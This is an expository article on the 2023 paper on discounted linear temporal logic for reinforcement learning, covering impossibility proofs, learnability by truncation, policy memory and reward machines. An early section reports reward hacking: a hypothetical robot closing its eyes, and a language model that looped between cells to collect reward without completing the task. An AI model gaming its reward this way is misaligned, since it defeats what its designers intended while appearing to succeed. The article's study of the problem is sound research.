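# Discounted linear temporal logic for policy synthesis and reinforcement learning: the 2023 paper by Alur, Trivedi and coauthors

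## Temporal-logic objectives and the proofs that they cannot be learned with guarantees (to 2022)

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to state goals in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. It uses formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing how events unfold over time, and adds discounting, so that a run of the system scores higher the sooner it succeeds or the later it fails. A learner can then get close to the best possible score within a number of samples that its user can compute in advance. Two groups had proved in 2021 that no learner can do this for ordinary LTL.

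### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Designers usually set a goal in reinforcement learning with a reward, a number that the learner receives after each step and tries to accumulate. They can easily choose these numbers badly. In reward hacking, a learner collects a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. The 2023 paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) on this point. There, Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess and might therefore close its eyes.

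The problem seen in the simple learners of that time also affects language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in small grid worlds, including a boat race where the intended task is to complete laps. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells, collecting reward from the same tile, and scored 12.66 out of a maximum of roughly 45 on a hidden measure of the intended task. Training smaller open models directly on the reward widened the gap between the reward they collected and the hidden score.

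*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which a careful designer can also fail. It uses the field's standard model, a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, one of them initial, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. In an unknown MDP, the learner can only sample from these distributions by acting. The agent in the example chooses between two actions at the start. Action a1 takes it through a bad state for one step, such as bumping into a table, and then to the goal. Action a2 normally takes it to the goal without passing through a bad state, but with some slip probability it lands in a different bad state and stays there forever.

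A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, based on the history so far. Here "take a1" and "take a2" are the only deterministic policies. In longer tasks the history matters. For example, a robot that must fetch a parcel and bring it back has to remember whether it has picked the parcel up. A policy has finite memory if it needs only a bounded summary of the past, as the robot's does.

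Suppose the designer wants the highest probability of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. Action a1 never achieves this, so a2 is right whenever the slip probability is below 1. To express this objective with rewards, the designer could give +1 for the goal and a penalty r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8. The total penalty for being stuck in a bad state forever then equals that of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 single visits. With a slip probability of 0.1, the expected penalty under a2 is half a visit, while a1 always incurs one visit, so any r above 0.16 makes a2 the better choice. With a slip probability of 0.3, the expected penalty under a2 is one and a half visits. Raising r then only makes a2 worse relative to a1, so no penalty makes a2 the better choice.

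### What LTL offers instead

Computer scientists first used LTL to verify that systems behave as intended. Its formulas describe infinite sequences of labels, where each state of the MDP carries as its label the basic propositions that hold there, such as "bad" or "goal". The formulas combine these propositions with "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬) and with four temporal operators: X (next), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). An infinite run either satisfies a formula or does not, and the value of a policy is the probability that its run does. For the example above, with a slip probability of 0.3 and an agent that stays at the goal once it arrives, the values are:

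| Formula | True of a run when | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X bad | the next state is bad | 1 | 0.3 |
| F goal | the run reaches the goal at some point | 1 | 0.7 |
| G ¬bad | no state is ever bad | 0 | 0.7 |
| ¬bad U goal | the goal comes, and nothing bad comes before it | 0 | 0.7 |

The last formula is exactly what the designer wanted, and it favours a2 for every slip probability below 1. Standard control problems also have short formulas. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give G up for balancing a pole on a cart, F goal for driving a car up a mountain, and F G up for a pendulum that must swing up and then stay up. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, add two practical advantages of such formulas: one can check a finished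 policy against the formula independently, and a learner that knows the formula beforehand can exploit its structure.

Learning algorithms maximise rewards, so most of the work up to 2021 converted formulas into rewards. Rewards that depend on history are commonly defined by a reward machine, which has finitely many states, moves between them according to the labels it reads, and gives a reward cₜ at each step t. The total reward for a run is the discounted sum c₀ + λc₁ + λ²c₂ + …, where λ is the discount factor. For ¬bad U goal, a machine with two states, "waiting" and "finished", is enough. It gives a reward of 1 if it reads goal while waiting, moves to "finished" at the first goal or bad label, and gives no reward after that. With λ = 0.8, the clean route takes two steps and has a total reward of 0.64. This one bit of memory therefore makes a2 the better choice, with an expected reward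 of 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448, compared with 0 for a1.

This repair does not work in general. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved that even for an objective as simple as F goal, there are states, actions and labels for which every discounted reward machine makes a wrong policy optimal under some transition probabilities. This happens because discounting reduces the reward for reaching the goal late. Suppose λ = 0.9 and the machine gives a reward of 1 on the first arrival at the goal. A policy that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.5, and otherwise never, has an expected discounted reward of 0.45. A policy with a 1% chance of arriving at each step reaches the goal with probability 1, but its expected discounted reward is only about 0.08. A discount factor closer to 1 would rank these two policies correctly, but the ranking would be wrong again if the chance per step were small enough.

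### The safety example

Even if a translation fails, some other algorithm might still learn LTL objectives directly. Ruling that out requires a precise definition of successful learning, and both groups used versions of the same one. A learning algorithm works in rounds. In each round it takes a step in the MDP or returns to the start, and outputs its current policy. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best achievable. The algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") for a class of objectives if there is a bound N, which depends only on the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the formula, 1/ε and 1/p, such that with probability at least 1 − p, at most N of all the policies it outputs are not ε-optimal. With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.1, for instance, a user could calculate N before the first trial and be at least 90% sure that no more than N policies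 would fall more than 0.05 short of the best achievable value.

That function does not take the transition probabilities as input. Efficient PAC-MDP algorithms still exist for discounted rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the hundredth step carries less than 0.003% of the total weight, so a small error in an estimated probability causes only a small error in value.

For a safety objective, the error in a learned policy's value can be as large as 1, the maximum. The 2023 paper shows this with an MDP that goes back to Littman and colleagues. The system starts in a safe state and has two actions. One always keeps it there, and the other moves it with probability δ to an unsafe state that it can never leave. The learner knows neither which action is which nor how large δ is. Under the objective "always stay safe", the safe action is worth 1. Repeating the other action keeps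 the system safe for k steps with probability (1 − δ)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows, so that action is worth 0 for any positive δ, even one in a billion.

The learner has to see a leak to tell the actions apart. Seeing one with 95% probability takes about 3/δ tries of the leaking action, or 299 tries for δ = 0.01 and about three million for δ = 0.000001. Any number of samples fixed in advance is therefore too few when δ is small enough.

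### Two proofs in the same year

Alur, Bansal and colleagues, then all at the University of Pennsylvania, formalized this by proving that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety objectives. A modified proof gives the same result for reachability, the objective of eventually getting to a target. Their MDPs differ slightly from the one above. The agent can stay in one safe state or move permanently to a second, and exactly one of the two carries a risk of moving to an unsafe state at each step. The two versions of the MDP differ in which state carries the risk. They first show that, for ε below one half, no policy is ε-optimal in both versions. If the second state is the risky one, an ε-optimal policy must stay in the first forever with probability at least 1 − ε. That same policy fails with at least that probability if the first state is the risky one.

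Suppose a PAC-MDP algorithm existed, and let N be its bound on the number of bad policies for p = 0.1. The bound is the same for both versions because they have the same states, actions and formula. Choose δ so small that, with probability at least 0.9, no leak appears in the first 2N + 1 rounds. (For N = 1,000, a δ of 0.00005 is small enough.) As long as no leak appears, both versions look exactly like an MDP with no leak. On the leak-free MDP, the algorithm would therefore have to output at most N bad policies for the first version in those rounds with probability at least 0.8, and the same holds for the second version. Both cannot happen in the same run, since each of the 2N + 1 policies is bad for at least one version. Two mutually exclusive events would then have probabilities adding up to at least 1.6, which is a contradiction.

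The same paper also considers an indirect approach, in which the learner uses samples from the original MDP to simulate a modified one and learns there with discounted rewards. Alur, Bansal and colleagues call such a reduction robust if nearly optimal policies in the modified MDP always translate back into nearly optimal ones in the original. They proved that no robust reduction from safety to discounted rewards exists if each simulated step uses at most one real step, or some other bounded number. A change of δ in the original changes the modified MDP by at most δ, so a small change has little effect on the discounted rewards even when it completely changes the safety of the original. They left open whether a reduction with no bound on the number of real steps could succeed.

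Yang and colleagues, at MIT and Brown University, worked on the question at the same time and published their result at IJCAI in 2022. They proved that an LTL formula is learnable with a PAC guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed horizon H such that the first H steps of a run always determine whether the run satisfies the formula. For example, "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but F a and G a are not.

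For F h, "eventually reach h", they use two MDPs in which both actions usually loop. In one MDP, the first action escapes to h with probability δ and the second escapes to a dead end with the same probability; in the other MDP, the roles are swapped. Any policy's probabilities of reaching h in the two MDPs add up to 1, so a learner that has seen no escape can do no better than guess. The learner therefore needs at least log(2p) / log(1 − δ) samples, where p is again the permitted probability of failure (the paper uses the two letters the other way round). For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 this is 1,609 samples, and the bound grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

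To extend this argument to every other non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each one has a run on which no finite number of steps settles whether the formula holds. For G safe, this is the run that stays safe forever. It satisfies the formula, but a single unsafe step after any number of safe ones would violate it. Labelling the loops and exits of the two MDPs with pieces of such a run makes satisfying the formula equivalent to reaching h, so the same bound applies. To show that finitary formulas are learnable, they compile the formula into a finite automaton, combine it with the MDP and run an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards. The automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so this result does not guarantee efficient learning for long formulas.

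Yang and colleagues prove the stronger result on learnability. The Penn group (Alur, Bansal and colleagues) gives a safety objective that cannot be learned with guarantees, while Yang and colleagues prove this for every non-finitary formula, even when the learner can sample any state directly. The Penn group counts bad policies over an endless run, whereas Yang and colleagues count the samples needed before the learner outputs a good policy, though they note that their proof adapts to the Penn group's count. Only the Penn paper has results on translations and reductions.

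Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms slow down as the theorem predicts. They combined five published ways of turning LTL into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, Double Q-learning and SARSA), giving 15 algorithms. The first task was F h in the two-action MDP, with five escape probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The second was reaching a goal in a grid with sticky cells and traps. For each of the 105 settings per algorithm and task, they repeated the training until they could estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum. In the example they plot in the main text, that frequency rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as samples increased, and the curve shifted to higher sample counts as escapes became rarer. The other algorithms and the second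 task gave similar results.

These environments are tiny, and the first was designed to be hard, so the experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test how often the difficulty arises. Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out that existing LTL algorithms work in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic MDPs may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

### Ways out known by 2022

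The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use only objectives with a finite horizon. If the system has to stay safe for just 100 steps and δ is one in a million, the leaking action has a value of 0.9999, and a learner that cannot tell the two actions apart loses almost nothing. But finite-horizon objectives are less expressive. With a fixed horizon, as the 2023 paper notes, "p happens again and again forever" (G F p) and "p eventually holds for good" (F G p) both reduce to "p holds at the last step".

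A second option is to know something about the environment beforehand, most often the smallest nonzero transition probability. If the user knows that no possible transition has a probability below 1%, 299 tries of an action without a leak are enough to call it safe with 95% confidence. Other algorithms rely on knowing which transitions are possible, or how long the MDP takes to settle into a steady state. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) write that the surviving guarantees for LTL still depend on a known minimum probability. They also prove that the same rare transitions make it impossible to certify from samples that a given policy reaches its target with probability 1, although this task sounds easier. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) adds mixing time and expected distance to the list of parameters in use, and argues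 that users typically know none of them.

Some algorithms offer a weaker guarantee. One that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger published in 2019 runs for a given time and returns a policy with whatever ε it can guarantee. In the worst case ε is 1, which guarantees nothing. Convergence in the limit, with no bound on the number of samples, is weaker still. Alur, Bansal and colleagues did not know whether even this was possible for all of LTL without extra knowledge. Le and colleagues later proved that it is, in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024).

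The remaining option is to change the objective. Several groups had replaced LTL with a relaxed version that has a tunable parameter and yields the right policy once the parameter is close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Littman and colleagues had instead changed the meaning of the operators, giving each a random expiry time, and Yang and colleagues named the learnability of such LTL-like languages as a question for future research. Discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced in 2014 for verification, is one of these languages.

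The 2023 paper brought together two lines of work. Alur, Bastani and Jothimurugan at Penn had been designing specification languages and learning algorithms that exploit them. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi at the University of Colorado Boulder, with colleagues elsewhere, had been translating omega-regular objectives into rewards. These are the objectives that a finite automaton on infinite sequences can recognise, and they include those written in LTL. Trivedi had commented on an early version of the Penn group's impossibility paper, and Yang and colleagues had run their experiments in Mungojerrie, a toolbox the Boulder researchers helped write.

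## Discounted LTL and its learning guarantee (2023)

Discounted LTL comes from verification. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), Almagor, Boker and Kupferman wanted to measure how well a system meets its specification, whereas ordinary LTL only distinguishes success from failure. Their example is the formula G (request → F response), which requires a response at some point after every request. A server satisfies it whether it responds after two steps or two million. They added a discounted "until" operator, which gives a run a value between 0 and 1 that falls as the wait grows. Users can choose any discount function that strictly decreases towards 0, such as λ^i or 1/(i + 1) for a wait of i steps.

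Their main result concerns model checking a known system without probabilities. The system's value is that of its worst run, and an algorithm decides whether this value reaches a given threshold. With exponential discounting, this problem is PSPACE-complete, as is model checking for ordinary LTL. A formula can take infinitely many values, but the algorithm only has to distinguish finitely many cases, because events far enough in the future cannot change the answer. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, called this cut-off the event horizon and used it to find a run whose value is within a chosen margin of the best. The 2023 learning guarantee relies on a similar cut-off.

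Littman and colleagues developed a related logic for reinforcement learning. With discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of an environment is also nearly optimal in the environment itself. LTL lacks this property, and they wanted a logic that has it. In their geometric LTL, each F, G or U expires at random, with the same probability at every step, so "eventually p" means that p must come true before the operator expires. To find a policy, they turn the formula into a small MDP that tracks progress and expiry, and combine it with the environment. One task was to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then go to a green cell. On a 25-cell grid, the combined MDP had 98 states. The optimal agent walked around a blue wall to reach red, then went through the wall to reach green, since the formula no longer ruled out blue at that point.

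Alur and colleagues found the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL unclear and built on the 2014 logic instead. Their version also discounts X and requires every temporal operator to have an exponential discount factor strictly below 1. The 2014 logic keeps the ordinary U alongside the discounted one, so it can still express "always safe" in the ordinary sense, and the impossibility proofs apply to it. Almagor and colleagues had already noted that a logic that discounts every eventuality can no longer express ordinary ones. Alur and colleagues accepted this loss to make learning possible.

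Learnability does not depend on discounting X or on using an exponential discount, because an ordinary X concerns only the next step and a discount of 1/(i + 1) also tends to 0. These two choices matter for the translation into reward machines, whose rewards lose value by a constant factor per step.

### How a run gets its value

Let [φ]ᵢ stand for the value of formula φ on the part of a run that starts at position i, where the first label is at position 0. Each temporal operator has its own discount factor λ. The value of a formula on the whole run follows from these rules:

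| Formula | Value |
|---|---|
| p (a proposition) | 1 if p holds at position 0, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 − [φ]₀ |
| φ or ψ | the larger of [φ]₀ and [ψ]₀ |
| X φ | λ · [φ]₁ |
| φ U ψ | sup over i ≥ 0 of min{ λ^i · [ψ]ᵢ, min over 0 ≤ j < i of λ^j · [φ]ⱼ } |

For each position i at which ψ could come true, the rule for U takes the minimum of the discounted value of ψ at i and the discounted values of φ at all earlier positions. The run's value is the largest of these minima (strictly, the supremum, since there are infinitely many). The value of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' values, F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. With λ = 1 throughout, these are the rules of ordinary LTL. The value of a policy is the expected value of its runs.

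For ¬bad U goal, a run that first reaches the goal at position n without visiting a bad state has value λ^n, and a run that visits a bad state first has value 0. In the slippery-action example, each action has the same value as it did under the two-state reward machine, but here the values come directly from the formula.

F p has the value λ^n if p first holds at position n, and 0 if p never holds. G p has the value 1 − λ^n if p first fails at position n, and 1 if it never fails. With λ = 0.9, F p has the value 0.349 on a run where p first holds at position 10. If p first fails at position 10, G p has the value 0.651, although the run violates G p in ordinary LTL.

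In the formula F G p ("p eventually holds for good"), F and G can have different discount factors, λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose p holds for a block of m steps starting at position n. At the start of the block, G p has the value 1 − λ₂^m, and F multiplies this by λ₁^n. The value of the run is the largest value of λ₁^n(1 − λ₂^m) among its blocks. A smaller λ₁ makes an early start more important, and a λ₂ closer to 1 makes a long block more important.

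Discounting can reverse the ranking that ordinary LTL gives. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, a run where p starts at position 5, holds for 100 steps and never holds again has value 0.374. A run where p starts at position 10 and holds forever has value only 0.349, even though it is the only one of the two that satisfies the formula in ordinary LTL. Similarly, for F goal, a policy that has an even chance of reaching the goal immediately can score higher than one that is certain to reach it late. This ranking is correct by definition in discounted LTL, but it is an error if discounted LTL is used as a translation of ordinary LTL.

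Discounted LTL preserves some distinctions that a fixed horizon loses, such as the difference between G F p and F G p. Suppose p holds at every second position, starting with the first. With discount factors of 0.9 for the outer operator and 0.99 for the inner one, G F p has a value of 0.991 and F G p has a value of 0.01, close to their values of 1 and 0 in ordinary LTL.

### The leaking action, discounted

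In the safety example, always choosing the leaking action is worth 0 under ordinary LTL, however small the leak probability δ. Under discounted G safe, a run that first becomes unsafe at position k is worth 1 − λ^k, which happens with probability δ(1 − δ)^(k − 1). Averaging over k gives the leaking action a value of

1 − δλ / (1 − λ + δλ).

For λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 0.990, while the safe action is worth 1. A policy that is certain to fail, after 10,000 steps on average, therefore counts as near-optimal for ε = 0.01.

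| δ | Average steps to failure | Ordinary G safe | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

This tolerance makes the objective learnable. With λ = 0.99, any leak with a probability below about 0.000102 reduces the value by less than 0.01, so a learner aiming for ε = 0.01 only has to detect larger leaks. If about 29,400 tries of an action produce no leak, the learner can rule out these larger leaks with 95% confidence. The user can calculate this number from λ and ε before the first trial, without knowing δ. With λ = 0.9999, the number rises to about three million.

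The drawback is that the objective no longer means "never fail". If the system retires with probability 1% at each step, which gives it an average life of 100 steps, then 0.990 is the probability that it retires before it fails. The probability of surviving a fixed horizon of 100 steps is almost the same, since 0.9999^100 is also about 0.990. It would be badly wrong to read 0.990 as a 99% chance of permanent safety.

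There is good reason to accept this drawback, since real systems do not run forever and a designer can choose λ to match the intended lifetime. For an average life of a million steps, λ would be 0.999999, and the action that leaks with probability 0.0001 would have a value of only about 0.01. The safe action is also the only optimal choice in this example for every λ strictly between 0 and 1. The leaking action can be near-optimal, however, which matters because a learner can guarantee only a near-optimal policy.

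Any objective with a sample bound independent of δ has a similar limitation. Suppose there are two possible environments, one where the first action leaks and one where the second does. For small enough δ, a learner with such a bound cannot tell them apart in time, so some policy has to count as near-optimal in both. But every policy keeps using at least one of the two actions forever, so it fails with probability at least one half in one of the environments. Changing the logic cannot avoid this, so users who need permanent safety must supply knowledge about the environment, such as a minimum transition probability.

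### Theorem 2: learning by truncation

The paper's second theorem states that a PAC-MDP algorithm exists for discounted LTL, even when the operators in a formula have different discount factors. In their proof sketch, Alur and colleagues ignore everything after a horizon T and solve the remaining finite problem with a known algorithm.

The first step is to choose T. If λmax is the largest discount factor in the formula, any T of at least log ε / log λmax will do, since λmax^T is then at most ε. The sketch asserts that two runs with the same labels up to the horizon differ in value by at most ε because of the strict discounting. An induction on the structure of the formula fills in the detail. The claim is that if two runs share their first k labels, the values of any formula on them differ by at most λmax^k:

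- For k = 0 this is trivial, because all values lie between 0 and 1. For larger k, a proposition has the same value on both runs, since it depends only on the first label.
- Negation leaves the difference unchanged, and taking the larger of two values cannot increase the greatest difference between the runs.
- For X φ, the runs share k − 1 labels from the next position on, so the values of φ there differ by at most λmax^(k − 1). Discounting multiplies this by at most λmax.
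- For U, consider the discounted value of either subformula at position i. If i is below k, the runs still share k − i labels from there, so the discounted values differ by at most λmax^i · λmax^(k − i) = λmax^k. If i is k or more, both discounted values lie between 0 and λmax^k. Minima and suprema cannot increase the greatest difference.

Setting k = T gives the required bound of ε.

In the second step, the algorithm unrolls the MDP for T steps. Each state of the unrolled MDP pairs an original state with the complete sequence of labels so far. The actions and their probabilities stay the same. The label sequence is necessary because the value of a formula depends on the whole history, whereas standard learning algorithms use a reward that depends on the current state.

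The third step defines this reward as 0 before time T and, at time T, as the value of the formula on the recorded labels, with every subformula counted as 0 beyond the end of the recording. This convention is arbitrary, but the first step implies that any other assumption about the future would change the value by at most ε.

Finally, a known PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards learns a policy within ε of the best one for the unrolled MDP. In the original MDP, the learner follows this policy for T steps and then acts arbitrarily. The proof sketch gives an error bound of 2ε for the result. In general, the safe bound is 3ε, because the learning error is ε and truncation can overstate the learned policy's value by ε and understate the best policy's value by another ε. The theorem still holds, because the user can run the algorithm with ε/3 in place of ε.

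The theorem holds only if the length of a formula includes the digits needed to write down its discount factors. In the definition of PAC-MDP, the bound N on the number of bad policies may depend on the formula's length but has no separate input for the discount factors. If length meant only the number of symbols, G safe would have the same length for every λ. For any proposed N, one could then choose δ so small that the learner probably sees no leak in time, and λ so close to 1 that the leaking action is still worth almost nothing, so the impossibility proof would apply again.

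### What the guarantee costs

For ε = 0.01, the horizon T is 44 steps with λmax = 0.9 and 459 steps with λmax = 0.99. A single proposition is either true or false at each step, so there are up to 2^44 label histories (about 18 trillion) in the first case and up to 2^459 (about 10^138) in the second. Halving ε adds about 7 steps to the horizon at λmax = 0.9 and about 69 at λmax = 0.99, and each extra step can double the number of histories. With two propositions, the maximum number of histories for a given horizon is squared.

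This does not contradict the theorem, because the paper's definition of PAC-MDP does not require N to be polynomial. The theorem separates discounted LTL from ordinary LTL, for which no bound exists, but it does not provide a practical algorithm for long horizons.

These figures are worst cases, and many problems have far fewer histories. In the safety example, the system can never return from an unsafe state, so only 459 label histories of length 459 are possible. For F p, one bit recording whether p has already held would be enough. The construction stores the full history because it has to work for every formula. When all discount factors in a formula are equal, a reward machine can replace the history with a finite memory that does not depend on ε.

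### A more general theorem from the same year

Truncation works for many objectives besides discounted LTL. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) follows up the same researchers' impossibility proof for LTL with a general condition under which learning is possible. They call an objective uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two infinite sequences with the same first H elements have values within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable.

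Yang and colleagues' proof closely resembles the one for Theorem 2. It cuts each run off at H and assigns it the value of one chosen infinite continuation. It then records the history of states and actions in an enlarged state space and applies an existing finite-horizon algorithm. They also dropped the polynomial requirement to concentrate on whether learning is possible at all. A second theorem bounds computing time as well as samples, provided a program can calculate the objective to any desired accuracy.

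Discounted LTL meets the first condition with H equal to T, as the induction above shows. It also meets the second if the discount factors are rational, because a program can evaluate the formula on a long enough prefix. Their definition of learning counts samples instead of bad policies, but the result carries over easily because a learner that keeps its final policy outputs only finitely many bad ones. Their theorem applies to one fixed objective at a time, so it does not matter how the digits of λ are counted.

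The existence of a learning algorithm for discounted LTL therefore follows from a more general result that Yang and colleagues published the same year at the AAAI conference. The CAV paper does not cite it. Yang and colleagues apply their theorem to reward machines, to an earlier conversion of LTL into rewards with tunable parameters, and to geometric LTL, but do not discuss discounted LTL. In Theorem 2, Alur and colleagues add the application to discounted LTL and an explicit horizon.

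Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues show this with an objective that gives the value 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. It is impossible to tell from any prefix of this sequence whether the pattern will continue forever, so the objective is not continuous. But in a finite MDP, a policy with finite memory has probability 0 of producing the pattern, so any such policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature.

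Yang and colleagues also give nested operators in geometric LTL a formal meaning. They replace each expiring operator with an ordinary one and an independent random "expired" event. The value of a run is the probability that it satisfies the resulting LTL formula. Once all operators expire at the same step, later steps don't affect the result, which gives the horizon for their proof. With two operators that each expire with probability 0.01 per step, the horizon for ε = 0.01 is about 46,000 steps, compared with 459 for discounted LTL with λ = 0.99.

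Discounted LTL and geometric LTL agree exactly on a single F or G applied to a proposition if the geometric operator expires with probability 1 − λ at each step. They differ once a formula combines several operators. Suppose λ = 0.9, p first holds at position 5 and q at position 10. Discounted LTL gives "F p and F q" the smaller of the two values, 0.349, so reaching p earlier would not raise it. Geometric LTL multiplies the two probabilities and gives 0.206, so any delay in reaching p lowers the value.

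## Computing optimal policies: memory and reward machines

The value of an "and" formula is the smaller of its parts' values, so the best policy often has to balance two goals. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the formula "G p and F ¬p", which requires p to hold always and also to fail eventually. No run satisfies it in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL with a single discount factor λ, a run on which p first fails at position k has the value min{1 − λ^k, λ^k}, so a later failure raises the first term and lowers the second.

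In the paper's example, the agent starts in a state where p holds. At each step it can stay there or move to a second state, where p is false and which it can never leave. The best policy leaves when the two terms are as close to equal as possible, after about k = log 0.5 / log λ steps. For λ = 0.9, it stays for 7 steps and earns 0.478. For λ = 0.99 it stays for 69 steps, and for λ = 0.999 it stays for 693. The policy has to count these steps, so the memory it needs is finite for each λ but grows as λ approaches 1. The same trade-off arises for "F p and G q" if the agent can reach p only by leaving the region where q holds.

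### Why mixed discount factors can require infinite memory

Every ordinary LTL formula has an optimal policy with finite memory in every finite MDP. This fails for discounted LTL, by the first theorem of the 2023 paper. The proof uses a three-state MDP. The agent starts in a waiting state, which it leaves with the same probability at each step, whatever it does. It then enters a middle state, where p₁ holds. It can stay there as long as it chooses before moving to a final state, where p₂ holds forever.

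The formula is "F G p₁ and F p₂". The F in front of G p₁ has the discount factor λ₁, and the other two operators have a larger one, λ₂. The first half of the formula favours a long block of p₁ that starts early, and the second half favours an early arrival at p₂. If the agent waits for k₀ steps and then stays in the middle state for k₁ steps, the run has the value

min{ λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) }.

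The agent has no control over k₀ and chooses k₁. A longer stay raises the first term and lowers the second, and the two are equal for a stay of

γ = log(1 + (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀) / log(1/λ₂).

The best whole number of steps is always within one of γ. Since λ₂/λ₁ is greater than 1, γ increases without limit as the wait gets longer. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.9, the numbers are:

| Steps waited (k₀) | Balancing stay (γ) | Best whole number of steps | Value of the run |
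|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.314 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 28 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 55 | 0.001 |

For long waits, each further step of waiting adds about 5.6 steps to the best stay.

A policy with finite memory cannot choose the best stay after every wait. It has finitely many memory states, so it must enter the middle state with the same memory after infinitely many different waits, and it then behaves the same way after all of them. The best stay is not the same for all of these waits, so the policy chooses a suboptimal stay after at least one. Every wait has a positive probability, so this lowers the policy's expected value. A policy that counts the wait and then chooses the best stay therefore does strictly better than any policy with finite memory.

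However, the loss can be very small. After a wait of k₀ steps, a stay is worth at most λ₁^k₀. With λ₁ = 0.5, a policy that acts optimally after waits of up to 10 steps and arbitrarily after longer ones loses less than 0.0005. The theorem therefore applies only to exact optimality and is compatible with the learning guarantee, which requires a policy within ε of the best.

If both discount factors are 0.9, the factor 0.9^k₀ appears in both terms and does not affect the best length of stay, so the agent should stay for 7 steps however long it has waited. Alur and colleagues use this cancellation to show that finite memory is always enough under uniform discounting, where all temporal operators in a formula share one discount factor.

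### Building a reward machine from a formula

The paper's third theorem states that every uniformly discounted formula has a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's value on every run. The proof builds the machine starting with the formula's propositions and working outwards.

Every machine in the construction pays between 0 and 1 − λ at each step. A machine that always pays 1 − λ has a total of 1, because (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1. It follows that after n steps, a machine can add at most λ^n to its total. The construction divides by λ, so it leaves out λ = 0, where the first label alone settles the value. Three of the cases are simple:

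- **A proposition p.** The machine has three states. From the start state, it moves to a paying state if the first label contains p, and to a non-paying state otherwise. It pays 1 − λ at every step in the first case and 0 at every step in the second, so the total is 1 or 0.
- **Negation.** The machine for ¬φ has the same states as the machine for φ, but pays 1 − λ − c wherever that machine pays c. The totals of the two machines add up to 1.
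- **Next.** The machine for X φ pays 0 for the first label and then runs the machine for φ. The delay of one step multiplies the total by λ.

The machine for "φ or ψ" has to end up with the larger of two totals without knowing in advance which one that will be. It runs the machines for φ and ψ side by side and keeps track of the difference between their totals so far. This difference shrinks towards the scale of λ^n as the run goes on, so the machine stores it in scaled form:

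ζ = (total for φ − total for ψ) / λ^n.

If the two machines output rewards r₁ and r₂ at the next step, the new value of ζ is (ζ + r₁ − r₂)/λ. Neither machine can add more than λ^n to its total from here on, so once ζ reaches 1, the machine for ψ can never overtake. The combined machine then drops it and continues with the machine for φ alone. At ζ = −1, it drops the machine for φ instead. Until it drops one, its reward at each step is the increase in the larger of the two totals. This is usually the reward of the machine that is ahead. If the trailing machine overtakes, it is that machine's reward minus the gap it had to close.

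### A worked example

The paper includes the machine for "p or X q" with λ = 2/3, so that 1 − λ = 1/3. This formula has the value 1 if p holds at the first position, 2/3 if p fails there and q holds at the second, and 0 otherwise. On a run that begins with "not p" and then q, the machine works as follows:

| Position | Label | Payment for p | Payment for X q | Combined payment | New ζ | Discounted total so far |
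|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | q | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/2 | 0.222 |
| 2 | any | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −5/4 | 0.370 |
| 3 | any | dropped | 1/3 | 1/3 | – | 0.469 |

The machine keeps giving a reward of 1/3 from then on. The total is 2/3 · (1/3) · (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 2/3, which is the formula's value.

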